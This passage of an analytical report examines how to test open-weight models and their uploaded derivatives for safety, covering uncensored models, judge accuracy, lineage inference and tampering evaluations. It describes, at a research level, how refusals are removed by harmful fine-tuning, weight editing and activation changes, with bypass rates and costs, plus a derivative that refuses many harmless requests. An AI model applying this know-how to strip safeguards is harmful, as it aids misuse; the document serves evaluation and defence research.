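An adapter does nothing without its base model, and the uploader may not say which one that is. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) report in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face name their parent. Suppose the veterinary college had published Alder-Vet as an adapter without mentioning Alder. A tester could rule out many base models because their dimensions don't fit, but Alder and all its fine-tuned derivatives would fit, and the adapter might behave quite differently on an uncensored derivative. Horwitz and colleagues found that most derivatives of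 image generators are adapters, so the problem is probably worst for the models used to make sexual deepfakes.

If a chat model's template is missing or wrong, the model may continue the user's text or produce nonsense. Depending on the scoring method, the same fault could make a model look dangerous in one study and safe in another. Messenger, whose activation scanner the previous section described, searched each answer for refusal phrases, so he would probably have counted a rambling answer without one as compliance. Sokhansanj counted nonsense and errors as refusals. Such failures made up only about 3% of the uncensored models' answers in his study, but he had chosen models that he could run. An automated test of unfamiliar uploads would need to record failed test runs separately from refusals and compliance.

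Larger models need more hardware to test. Messenger ran his two-to-three-minute tests on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with 40 gigabytes of memory. His largest model, with nine billion weights, takes up only about 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At that precision, the largest of the recent releases described earlier, with 952 billion weights, would need 48 such chips just to fit in memory. Compressing it to 4 bits per weight would reduce that to 12, but the tester would then be testing a compressed copy.

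Image editors and video models need their own prompts and scorers. Testing an image editor also requires a picture to edit, and a video model has to generate many frames for every prompt. Sokhansanj excluded image generators, and Messenger tested only language models. AI Forensics showed that a tester can check image editors for one harm with one picture and one instruction, but a test for fraud or violent imagery would need other materials.

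### Scoring the answers

Twenty answers from each of three million models would make 60 million answers, far too many for people to read. Testers therefore use another language model as a judge or search for phrases typical of refusals.

Some judges are much better than others. Sokhansanj compared five of them with his own labels for 300 randomly chosen answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with 99.7% of his labels on whether an answer complied, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b with 94.3%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with only 68.3%. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025), two people labelled the answers of 20 systems to ten prompts and agreed on 195 of the 200. GPT-5's correlation with the human labels was about 0.98, compared with 0.79 for the open model GLM-4 and 0.75 for phrase matching.

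Agnihotri and colleagues found a negative correlation for gpt-oss, which is hard to reconcile with the 94.3% in the other study. The instructions to the judge or the size of the model may explain the difference. Either way, a judge that did well in one study needs to be checked again in the set-up where it will be used.

Phrase matching takes almost no compute, but it tends to overcount refusals because it can count a standard disclaimer as one. Answers that open with a warning and then provide help are particularly hard to classify. Smaller judge models tend to undercount refusals because they miss indirect ones.

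Sending more prompts does not correct a judge's errors. Suppose that Alder complies with 5% of harmful requests, and that the judge mislabels 10% of compliant answers and 10% of non-compliant ones. The judge will correctly label 4.5% of all answers as compliant and wrongly label another 9.5% as compliant, so Alder's measured compliance rate will be 14% however many prompts the tester sends. A model that complies with half of the requests would still have a measured rate of 50%, because the two kinds of error would cancel out.

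A compliance rate is also a better measure of how often a model attempts harmful requests than of how much harm its answers could do. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that complied with a request for insults. One wrote a mild remark about the economy and the other produced a list of abuse, but the judge gave both answers the same label. Similarly, a very small model can comply with a request for malware but produce code that does not work.

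### 8,608 models profiled, 20 tested

Sokhansanj found the models by searching their names, tags and model cards for terms associated with removing safeguards. By 9 September 2025 he had 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of these models may never have had their refusals removed.

He ran 20 of them, or about 0.2%, because testing them all would have taken too much computing power. He also ran five unmodified models for comparison. He gave each model 50 prompts, which DeepSeek's R1 model had drafted and he had edited. He avoided the standard public prompt sets because makers of uncensored models may have trained on them.

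Counting partial compliance, the uncensored models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The figures in an earlier preprint were 74.1% and 18.8%. Both gaps are far too large to be due to chance in the choice of models.

The average may still not hold for all 8,608. Sokhansanj took the top-ranked candidate from each model family, using a ranking that favoured large and recent models. This gave him variety, but not a random sample of what people upload. Size, at least, seems to matter little, since one model with about 14 billion weights complied more often than many larger ones. Officially released models do not always refuse either. One of the unmodified models, a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on output from DeepSeek's own model, complied with 39% of the requests.

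### Time and precision

Running 20 prompts on each of three million models would take 125,000 machine-hours, or about 14 machine-years, at 2.5 minutes per model, the middle of Messenger's range. That seems affordable for a large company, but the estimate excludes downloads and failed runs, and assumes every upload is a small language model. Messenger also limited each answer to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), while Sokhansanj allowed up to 5,000. A model that reasons at length might reach the 256-token limit before it either answers or refuses.

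Twenty prompts also give an imprecise result. If a model complies with a proportion p of the requests that a tester might send, and the tester picks n of them at random, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 20 prompts, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of 22 percentage points, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 28% and 72%. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. The table assumes that test time is proportional to the number of prompts.

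| Prompts per model | Margin around 50% | Time per model | Three million models | The 44,000 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points | 2.5 minutes | 14 machine-years | 11 weeks |
| 100 | 10 points | 12.5 minutes | 71 machine-years | 1 machine-year |
| 385 | 5 points | 48 minutes | 275 machine-years | 4 machine-years |

These margins apply to an overall compliance rate. A platform that wants the rate for a single subject, such as fraud or self-harm, needs enough prompts on that subject. SORRY-Bench, the set of harmful requests that Fraser and colleagues used, has ten prompts in each of 44 categories, which leaves a margin of 31 points within a category. Reducing the margin to 5 points in every category would take almost 17,000 prompts, or about 35 hours per model at Messenger's speed.

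Results can also vary between runs of the same model, because chat programs usually choose their words partly at random. Fraser and colleagues sent the same prompts to the same models five times and got different scores. One model refused a request for racist abuse in one run and complied in another. Testers can turn the randomness off, but then they are not testing the model as most people use it.

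Twenty prompts are too few to show whether Alder-Vet has become 10 percentage points more compliant than Alder, but they are usually enough to tell an ordinary chat model from an uncensored one. Suppose that ordinary models comply with 19.2% of requests and uncensored ones with 80%, as in Sokhansanj's averages, and that a tester flags any model that complies with at least 10 of the 20. The tester would wrongly flag an ordinary model about once in 530 tests and miss an uncensored one about once in 1,800.

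If 12,182 of three million models were uncensored, as in the previous section's illustration, this test would miss about seven of them and wrongly flag about 5,600 others. Giving each flagged model the full 385 prompts would add less than two machine-years, bringing the total to about 16, compared with 275 for giving all three million models the full set.

Real models are less clearly divided into two groups. The Qwen version that complied with 39% of requests would reach the cut-off about one time in five. The test would also flag models that nobody trained to refuse.

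### Choosing the most informative prompts

A tester can also save time by leaving out prompts whose answers are easy to predict. If almost every model refuses a request, one more refusal reveals little. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives a way to measure how informative each prompt is. It places models and prompts on the same scale. A model's position θ represents its willingness to comply, and a prompt's position b is the willingness at which a model has an even chance of complying with it. The probability of compliance is:

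P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number a describes how sharply the prompt separates models on either side of b. The information that one answer provides about θ is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the model is equally likely to comply or refuse. For a prompt with a = 2, the information is 1 when P is 50% but only 0.19 when P is 95%. The standard error of the estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. Twenty such prompts with P at 50% would therefore give a standard error of 0.22, and a tester would need about 105 with P at 95% for the same precision.

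An adaptive test chooses each prompt based on the model's earlier answers. It starts with a prompt in the middle of the scale. If the model complies, the next prompt is one that fewer models comply with, and if it refuses, the next is one that more models comply with. After each answer, the test recalculates θ, the model's estimated position on the scale, and it stops when the estimate is precise enough. A fixed short test is simpler because it sends every model the same small set of informative prompts.

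Both kinds need a and b for every prompt, and a tester can estimate these only from the results of many models that have already taken the full test. Hugging Face's retired Open LLM Leaderboard left such results for capability questions. For harmful requests, the results would have to come from uncensored models as well as ordinary ones, because removing refusals may change which prompts are difficult.

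Sokhansanj's results suggest that the prompts ordinary models refuse most are not the ones uncensored models refuse most. The unmodified models complied with almost none of the requests for harmful instructions, such as scripts for fraud, while the uncensored ones complied with more than 75%. Compliance rose least for prompts about bias and stereotypes, and the uncensored models complied with these much less often than with other kinds. If prompts were ranked by how rarely models comply, a request for a fraud script would therefore sit near the top of a scale based on ordinary models, but much lower on one based on uncensored models. An adaptive test that used the first scale could choose the wrong prompts for uncensored models and misjudge how readily they comply.

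A shortening method's accuracy on capability tests is therefore weak evidence that it will work on safety tests. A tester could check a shortened safety test by comparing its results with the full test's on uncensored derivatives not used in calibration. A short test also relies heavily on its few most informative prompts, so uploaders who learn those prompts can more easily train a model to pass.

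Shortening the test also saves only a limited amount of time, because each model must still be installed. Lin and colleagues give ten minutes as the minimum for installation. At that minimum, installing a model and testing it with 385 prompts takes about 58 minutes. Cutting the test to 40 prompts reduces the total to 15 minutes, but cutting it further to 20 saves only another two and a half. At that point the tester would save more time by installing models faster or by not installing some of them.

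### Whether derivatives inherit a result

Testing one member of each model family would take far less work than testing all of them, but it would help only if the others behaved like the one tested. To examine how ordinary fine-tuning changes safety, Fraser and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B on two widely used question-and-answer datasets from which earlier researchers had removed anything related to safety. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random choices during training), and saved intermediate versions. This gave them 150 fine-tuned versions to test with SORRY-Bench.

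Every fine-tuned model complied with more harmful requests than the model it started from. Two versions of Llama trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. Even if an uploader documented the whole training procedure, a tester could not closely predict the compliance rate.

The increase seems to have come from the content of the training data. When Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the same questions and then trained it on its own answers, compliance rose much less.

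Part of the increase may have another explanation. The study describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the repositories of the versions without chat training. Such a version may fail to help with a harmful request because it has not learned to follow instructions, rather than because it refuses. Training it on questions and answers would then raise compliance by teaching it to answer at all. This would also fit the smaller effect of training it on its own answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that fine-tuning changes a safety score than that fine-tuning removes safety training.

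Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested third-party derivatives from Hugging Face. They began with about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models, filtered them by keyword and by the quality of their model cards' documentation, and chose a varied set by hand. Their main test covered 14 models from two families, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. It used 15 public benchmarks and measured several properties separately, including resistance to harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones.

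The Llama derivatives scored, on average, 4.9 points lower for safety than the official chat version. That average includes the version from before chat training, which is not really a derivative of the chat model. Without it, the average drop is 3.1 points. The Qwen derivatives scored, on average, 0.7 points higher for safety than their base. Neither average helps much in predicting how a particular model will behave.

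| Derivative | Change in safety, points | Change in acceptance of harmless requests, points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, for writing code | −3 | +13 |
| Llama, refusals removed | −2 | −2 |
| Qwen, for writing code | −13 | −9 |
| Qwen, trained on harmful examples | −3 | −19 |
| Qwen, for calling software functions | +18 | −30 |

The last model became safer but much less useful, since it also refused many more harmless requests. Safety fell far more in the coding model than in the one trained on harmful examples, so a derivative's stated purpose is a poor guide to its safety. Han and Takahashi also found that a safety note in the model card did not reliably predict the results.

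The small loss in the Llama model with its refusals removed is surprising. Perhaps the removal worked badly, or the base model rarely refused in the first place.

Fourteen hand-picked models cannot establish how often derivatives lose safety across the platform. The selection favoured documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. But the table does show that derivatives can be safer than their base model as well as much less safe.

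Moderate compression seems to be a milder change. Sokhansanj found no systematic relation between how far a model had been compressed and how often it complied, and the second most compliant model in his test was a 5-bit version. But he compared different models, so he could not isolate the effect of compressing any one of them. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kumar and colleagues in which compression to 2 bits made models more vulnerable than compression to 4 or 8 bits. A 4-bit copy of Alder may therefore behave much like the original, but a tester should not assume the same of a 2-bit copy.

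### Inferring lineage from weights and outputs

Even a tester who only wants to group compressed copies has to know which model each one was made from. Horwitz and colleagues propose a "Model Atlas", a graph that would link every public model to the models made from it. They built the first part, covering more than 60,000 models, from the parent models that uploaders had named, but someone would have to infer the rest.

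Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative stays much closer to its base than to an unrelated model. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) uses the weights to reconstruct family trees without documentation. It treats the task as finding a minimal spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the models with the smallest total distance.

Suppose Alder-Vet is 3 units from Alder, the model tuned for fiction is 4 units from Alder, and the two derivatives are 5 units apart. Two links are enough to connect all three models, and the total distance is shortest, at 7 units, when each derivative is linked to Alder. Distance is the same in both directions, so the method also needs other evidence in the weights to tell which model came first. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* reports success on complex trees.

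The hobbyist's merged model has two parents, so it fits in the graph that Horwitz and colleagues propose but not in a tree, which allows each model only one parent. Comparing every pair of models would also be difficult, because three million models form about 4.5 trillion pairs. Sorting the models by architecture first would eliminate most of these pairs, and comparing each upload only with known base models would eliminate many more.

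Similar models can also have weights that look different. Horwitz and colleagues explain that reordering the units within a layer can rearrange a network's weights without changing its behaviour, so comparing weights number by number may miss that two models are related. They recommend methods that avoid this problem, such as examining how models respond to inputs.

Outputs can reveal lineage too. A tester can give two models the same unfinished texts and count how often they choose the same next word. If unrelated models agreed 40% of the time and one pair agreed 85%, that pair would probably have a common origin. But a model can also learn to imitate another by training on its answers, as DeepSeek's version of Qwen did, so similar outputs do not prove that one model's weights came from the other's.

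A tester who has a family graph can use results from a few models to estimate the results of many others. Horwitz and colleagues tried this on 17,500 relatives of Mistral 7B, only 300 of which had scores on a truthfulness test. They estimated each missing score by averaging the scores of the nearest relatives in the graph, and report that this worked "surprisingly well". If the same proportion were enough everywhere, a tester could cover three million models by running about 51,000. At 385 prompts each, that would take under five machine-years, compared with 275 for testing all three million.

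Estimating a model's safety from the average score of its relatives could miss the models that matter most. Truthfulness may change gradually from one relative to the next, but somebody can remove a model's refusals in a single step. Suppose that Alder has 1,000 derivatives, ten of them uncensored, and a tester runs 20 at random. That is a slightly larger share than had scores in the Mistral family, yet there is about an 82% chance that none of the 20 is uncensored. In that case, the tester would estimate a low rate of compliance with harmful requests for all 1,000 models, including the ten that answer most of those requests.

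Testers could save more work by using lineage on repackaged models, whose makers did not intend to change how they behave. At least 4,609 of Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories contained GGUF files, and one account had uploaded 1,593 of the 8,608. If testers could match each compressed copy to its original, they might test the original in full and send the copy only 20 prompts. Those prompts would usually reveal a jump in the compliance rate from 19% to 80%, but not a rise of 10 points.

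## What tampering evaluations show and what they cost

The tests in the previous section run a model as its uploader published it. For an open-weight model this understates the risk, because a misuser can change the weights first. Suppose that Alder refuses 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon. That figure applies only to the unmodified model. It doesn't measure how useful Alder's answers would be to someone who had removed the refusals, and another model with the same refusal rate might be far more dangerous once its refusals were removed.

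Someone who wants to misuse a model can train it further on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, or suppress refusals without any training by editing the weights. They can also leave the weights unchanged and alter the model's activations while it runs. Further training can also give the model new knowledge or skills. Users with harmless aims can weaken safeguards too, as Fraser and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models on ordinary questions and answers.

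### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compare a model before and after they have removed its safeguards, and call the difference the safety gap:

safety gap = dangerous capability with safeguards removed − dangerous capability with safeguards intact

The team works at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley. The direct way to measure dangerous capability would be to give the model realistic requests for help with an attack and have experts mark the answers. The researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore measured knowledge and willingness separately and multiplied the two:

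effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the model's score on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are generally harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The software also compares only the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the start of its reply, so it gets an answer even from a model that was about to refuse. The compliance rate is the share of 1,111 open-ended requests for help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks that the model complies with. A model that answers 80% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and complies with 5% of the harmful requests has an effective capability of 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. If someone removes its refusals, that could rise to 0.80 without the model learning anything new.

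Dombrowski and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They removed the safeguards in two ways, by further training on a small set of harmful examples and by editing the weights. The table shows the results for biology, calculated from their published accuracy and compliance figures. It uses the edited version of each model except the smallest Qwen and the largest Llama. Editing failed on those two, so the table uses the versions with further training.

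| Model | Safeguards intact | Safeguards removed | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
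| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with size, which is broadly right, though the increase isn't steady. The Llama gap is largest at 8 billion parameters because the unmodified 70-billion model already complied with 18% of the biology requests. The 405-billion model's figure isn't comparable with the others in its family because it comes from the method that was usually less effective. With further training alone, Llama's capability after removal rises with each increase in size, from 0.33 to 0.68.

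In the Qwen family, much of the widening in the gap comes from differences among the untouched models. The two smallest complied with about three-quarters of the requests as released, so there was little refusal left to remove, while the two largest complied with about a fifth. A small gap can therefore mean that a model is harmless, or that it never had effective safeguards. A model's capability after removal is a better guide to danger than the gap, which shows how much of the model's apparent safety depends on removable safeguards.

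The scores are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. A model that guessed at random would get a quarter of the exam questions right, so it would score 0.25 if it complied with every request. The smallest Llama's 0.38 looks less alarming compared with that baseline. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may be worse at giving practical help than at answering exam questions, in which case multiplying its exam accuracy by its compliance rate overstates its capability.

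Tampering can damage a model as well as make it compliant. After training on harmful examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave good answers to 70% of harmless trivia questions, down from 93%, although its accuracy on multiple-choice exams had not changed. An evaluator who measured only compliance and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this drop. The edited version gave good answers to 92% of the trivia questions.

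### Searching for the worst alteration

The result of a tampering evaluation depends on how hard the evaluators try to break the model's defences. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, but other teams have broken the best defences with only several hundred. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites this discrepancy from a review by Casper and colleagues and introduces a common benchmark to reduce it.

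One study tested nine attacks on each of 21 language models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with up to eight billion parameters. Two attacks used only ordinary text, to imitate a user who weakens safeguards by accident. Six trained the model on harmful material in different forms, and the ninth changed the model's internal representation of a prompt while the model ran.

Each training attack has settings, such as how long to train, and the wrong ones can make a vulnerable model look robust. So the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings for every combination of model and training attack. A search program used the earlier results to choose the settings for each new trial. They ran the ninth attack with fixed settings because one run took seven to eight times as much computing as a training attack.

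After each trial, the researchers scored the altered model for harm and usefulness. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. Usefulness was measured by accuracy on 560 questions from a difficult general-knowledge exam. The researchers discarded any version whose accuracy had fallen by more than a tenth and reported the highest harm score among the rest.

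Suppose the evaluators had altered Alder in three ways. One version has a harm score of 0.9 but has lost half its accuracy, another scores 0.8 and has lost 5%, and the third scores 0.6 and has lost 1%. The reported result would be 0.8, the highest score among the versions within the limit on lost accuracy. Without that limit, the evaluators would report models that agree to everything but can do almost nothing. One Qwen model lost about 41 percentage points of accuracy in the version with the highest harm score.

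All 21 models had a worst-case harm score above 0.74, including five versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama that other researchers had strengthened against attacks. The most damaging attacks usually trained a model on harmful requests together with a framing that encourages it to comply. One of the strengthened models refused 38% of requests after malicious tampering, compared with 10% for the ordinary version. But its exam accuracy was only 18% before any attack, while the other four strengthened models scored at least 40%, so few people would choose it over the ordinary version.

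Small models can also seem to resist tampering when they are only less capable. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen base model had an average harm score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the eight-billion-parameter version. The two models refused at similarly low rates, but the small model's answers were vaguer and less convincing.

Even a thorough search gives only a lower bound on the harm. An earlier version of the study, which used less harmful training data, put that bound at 0.68 for all the models rather than 0.74, although the models had not become weaker in the meantime. The usefulness test can also miss relevant abilities, because changes in the exam score were unrelated to changes in a test of biological research skills. A model version that Hossain and colleagues discarded might still have been useful to someone planning a biological attack.

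### Tests of gpt-oss and GLM-5.3

OpenAI tested gpt-oss under tampering before it released the weights in August 2025. Besides removing refusals, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using hacking exercises. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It might have slightly increased what was possible in biology with open-weight models. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

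This is close to what a worst-case test should be, but OpenAI was judging its own product. The comparison with other open-weight models also relies on a standard that changes as new models are released. If each developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than those already available, many individually acceptable increases in danger could add up to a large one.

Other large developers had published much less. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found nothing in public documents suggesting that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models after trying to remove the safeguards. Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but gave no methods or results. It is unclear whether any developer has since published a test like OpenAI's before releasing a frontier open-weight model. The Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety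 testing because the model had become better at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay does not prove that the company tested altered versions.

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's safeguards after the model's release. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that they bypassed the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that a deceptive prompt worked 64% of the time, another method that leaves the weights unchanged worked 92% of the time, and the 100% came from a version whose refusals the researchers had removed.

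That version refused about 3%, 2% and 12% of the requests in three standard sets of harmful prompts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives the average, about 6%. The altered model did as well as the original on scientific tasks and lost only a few per cent on some cyber tests. According to ITmedia, removing the refusals took about 2,200 GPU-hours (hours on one data-centre chip) and cost about $4,400, the higher of the prices reported for the study.

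Removing the model's refusals changes a great deal for a user who asks directly, because the untouched model often refuses plain harmful requests. It adds only eight percentage points for a user who knows the 92% method. GLM-5.2, the previous version, had even fewer refusals to remove. It refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, so its safety gap on those tasks would be about zero.

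Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and argues for regulation. CAISI, a US government centre, had separately rated GLM-5.3 as highly capable in cybersecurity twelve days earlier. That rating supports Anthropic's findings about the model's skills, but not its figures for the altered version.

### The cost of a search

The cost of testing one model in this way is roughly:

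cost = attacks × settings × (hours to tamper + hours to test) × price per hour

Suppose an evaluator tries nine attacks with ten settings each, and each run takes one hour on one chip to alter and test the model. That makes 90 hours per model. Testing 3,471 models, roughly the number of uncensored models on Hugging Face excluding compressed copies, would take 312,390 hours. Testing three million models would take 270 million hours, about 112 times as long as giving them all the 385-prompt behavioural test.

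Published figures can replace some of these assumptions. The price ITmedia reports for GLM-5.3 works out to $2 an hour. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each of eight attacks, or 320 runs per model. Their ninth attack was equivalent to about eight more runs, bringing the total to about 328 per model.

| Models tested | Hours with 90 runs each | Cost | Hours with 328 runs each | Cost |
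|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | $180 | 328 | $656 |
| 3,471 | 312,390 | $625,000 | 1.1 million | $2.3 million |
| The 44,000 most downloaded | 4 million | $7.9 million | 14 million | $29 million |
| Three million | 270 million | $540 million | 984 million | $2 billion |

The estimate of one hour per run is still a guess, because Hossain and colleagues do not publish their total computing time, but it seems reasonable for a small language model. At Messenger's speed, 385 prompts alone would take 48 minutes, although software that processes many prompts at once could be much faster. If a run took 15 minutes, every figure in the table would fall by three-quarters.

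An hour is far too little for large models. The 405-billion-parameter Llama was too big for Dombrowski and colleagues' standard method, even on a machine with eight H100 chips, so they had to write separate software and train a compressed version. If each of 328 runs took the 2,200 hours that Anthropic spent altering GLM-5.3, testing that one model would take about 720,000 hours and cost $1.4 million. This estimate is probably too high, since the 2,200 hours may already include trying several settings, but a full search on a frontier model still seems to be a project for a large laboratory or a government.

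Someone who wants to misuse a model can spend much less, because they need only one alteration that works. Trying 40 settings of a single attack on a small model would cost $80 at these prices, and repeating a setting that somebody else has found would cost about $2. Downloading an uncensored model is free. For the largest models, altering the model may cost less than running it, since Tom's Hardware points out that running GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing.

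An evaluator who claims that a model resists tampering has to search more widely than a misuser, because the claim is false if any attack succeeds, including one that nobody has invented yet. An evaluator who only wants to show that a model's safeguards can fail may stop at the first success, as the misuser does. Since all 21 models in TamperBench failed, most of these searches would probably end early. If 40 runs were enough on average, covering the 44,000 most downloaded models would cost about $3.5 million instead of $29 million.

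Since an ordinary model's safeguards will almost certainly fail, a tester could skip the tampering, assume that they fail, and measure what the model knows. In the biology tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, the untouched model's exam accuracy predicted its effective capability after its safeguards were removed well, at least for larger models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had an accuracy of 0.73 and an effective capability of 0.73, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen had 0.84 and 0.82. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy was 0.57 but effective capability was only 0.38, because the edited model still refused a third of the requests.

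This shortcut suits exam questions that a model will answer in its original state, but not tasks in which the model has to carry out an attack. SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. If an open-weight model refused as consistently, an evaluator would have to remove the refusals before measuring the model's capabilities.

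### Leaving out redundant attacks

An evaluator could also save computing by dropping attacks that add nothing. Each training attack takes 40 of the 328 runs in TamperBench's search, or about 12% of the computing. If one of them always found the worst case, running it alone would save the other 88%.

It is not yet clear which attacks evaluators can safely drop. An attack is redundant only if, for every model, one of the remaining attacks produces a harm score at least as high, so a low average score is a poor reason to drop one. Suppose that attack A produces harm scores of 0.85 on Alder and 0.60 on another model, while attack B produces 0.50 and 0.80. Attack A has the higher average, but an evaluator who ran only A would underestimate the second model's harm score by 0.20.

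The TamperBench results suggest which attacks might be worth running, but they don't settle the choice. In the earlier version of the study, training a small set of extra weights on harmful examples worked at least as well as retraining the whole model for 14 of the 21 models, and took less computing. For the other seven, retraining the whole model may have exposed worse behavior. Harmful training in another language was about as damaging as ordinary harmful training, so running both may be wasteful. Hossain and colleagues found that the framing attacks were "typically" the most damaging, so these attacks may not have been the worst in every case.

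Attacks that are redundant today may also become necessary if developers train their models to pass the tests. One of the five strengthened Llama models was trained with a method that simulates the removal of refusals, to prepare the model for that alteration. A shared testing effort could reduce this risk by running a short list of attacks on every model and the full set on a random sample, including some models with new defences.

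Evaluators can cut fewer harm tests than attacks. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, the measures of harm tended to rise together and most measures of usefulness tended to fall together, so a few of each are enough. But changes in harm were largely independent of changes in usefulness, so every altered model needs both kinds of test.

### Testing only base models

The largest saving would come from tampering only with base models and treating each one's result as the upper limit for every model made from it. If three million models came from 1,000 base models (an invented number), the full search would cost about $656,000 instead of $2 billion.

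Alder-Vet is one of the models that somebody could make from Alder, so it cannot be more dangerous than the worst of them. But an evaluation is sure to find that worst model only if it tries every possible change. Real evaluators try nine attacks, or two, so their results set an upper limit only on the danger of derivatives whose makers did nothing more powerful.

The evidence supports the idea for the removal of refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues edited the refusals out of nine models and tested each on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Accuracy never rose by more than one percentage point or fell by more than two. GLM-5.3 also kept most of its abilities when Anthropic removed its refusals (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). So a hobbyist's uncensored version of Alder is unlikely to be much more dangerous than an altered version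 that an evaluator has already measured. The same should hold for compressed copies, since rounding the weights adds no knowledge.

The results of tampering depend on which version of a model the evaluator starts with. Hossain and colleagues found that malicious tampering made the Llama chat versions more harmful than the base versions, which had no chat training. At one billion parameters, the average harm score was 0.74 for the chat version and 0.57 for the base version. Chat training had apparently made the models better at following instructions, and they kept that skill when they lost their refusals. In the Qwen family, the base versions became more harmful than the chat versions. An evaluator who wants an upper bound on harmfulness should therefore tamper with both versions and use the higher score.

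The ceiling is more likely to fail when a derivative's maker adds new data. GLM-5.3 may be an example. It counts as a derivative because Z.ai made it by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. ITmedia reports that in an Anthropic test of taking full control of a program, GLM-5.2 succeeded in none of the tasks and GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100. A ceiling of zero, measured on GLM-5.2, would have been too low for GLM-5.3. The difference could be due to chance, and few uploaders have Z.ai's resources. But the example illustrates how fine-tuning could do more than reveal existing abilities, which is also why OpenAI trained gpt-oss on dangerous tasks instead of only removing its refusals.

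Some developers filter dangerous subjects out of the training data as a precaution, which can make this problem worse. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, though one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Removing the refusals from a filtered model would reveal little, because the model never learned the dangerous material. A derivative trained on that material could then far exceed the ceiling. Casper and colleagues accept that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to increase the amount of training and data needed.

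Merges raise a different difficulty because they can combine skills from two parent models. Suppose an attack requires a model to find a flaw and then exploit it. One parent succeeds at the first step 80% of the time and at the second 30% of the time, and the other parent's rates are reversed. If the steps are independent, each parent completes the whole attack 24% of the time. A merged model that succeeded at each step 70% of the time would complete it 49% of the time, about twice as often as either parent. Merging could just as easily weaken both skills. Neither the Safety Gap Toolkit nor TamperBench includes merges among its alterations, so their results do not show how often a merged model exceeds its parents.

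The most harmful part of an image generator may be its adapter. An adapter trained on photographs of a particular woman adds her likeness, which the base model may never have learned, so no test of the base model could reveal it. If the base model can already produce sexual images of invented people, the evaluator would have to assign the same high ceiling on potential harm to all its derivatives, whether an adapter depicts her or imitates watercolours.

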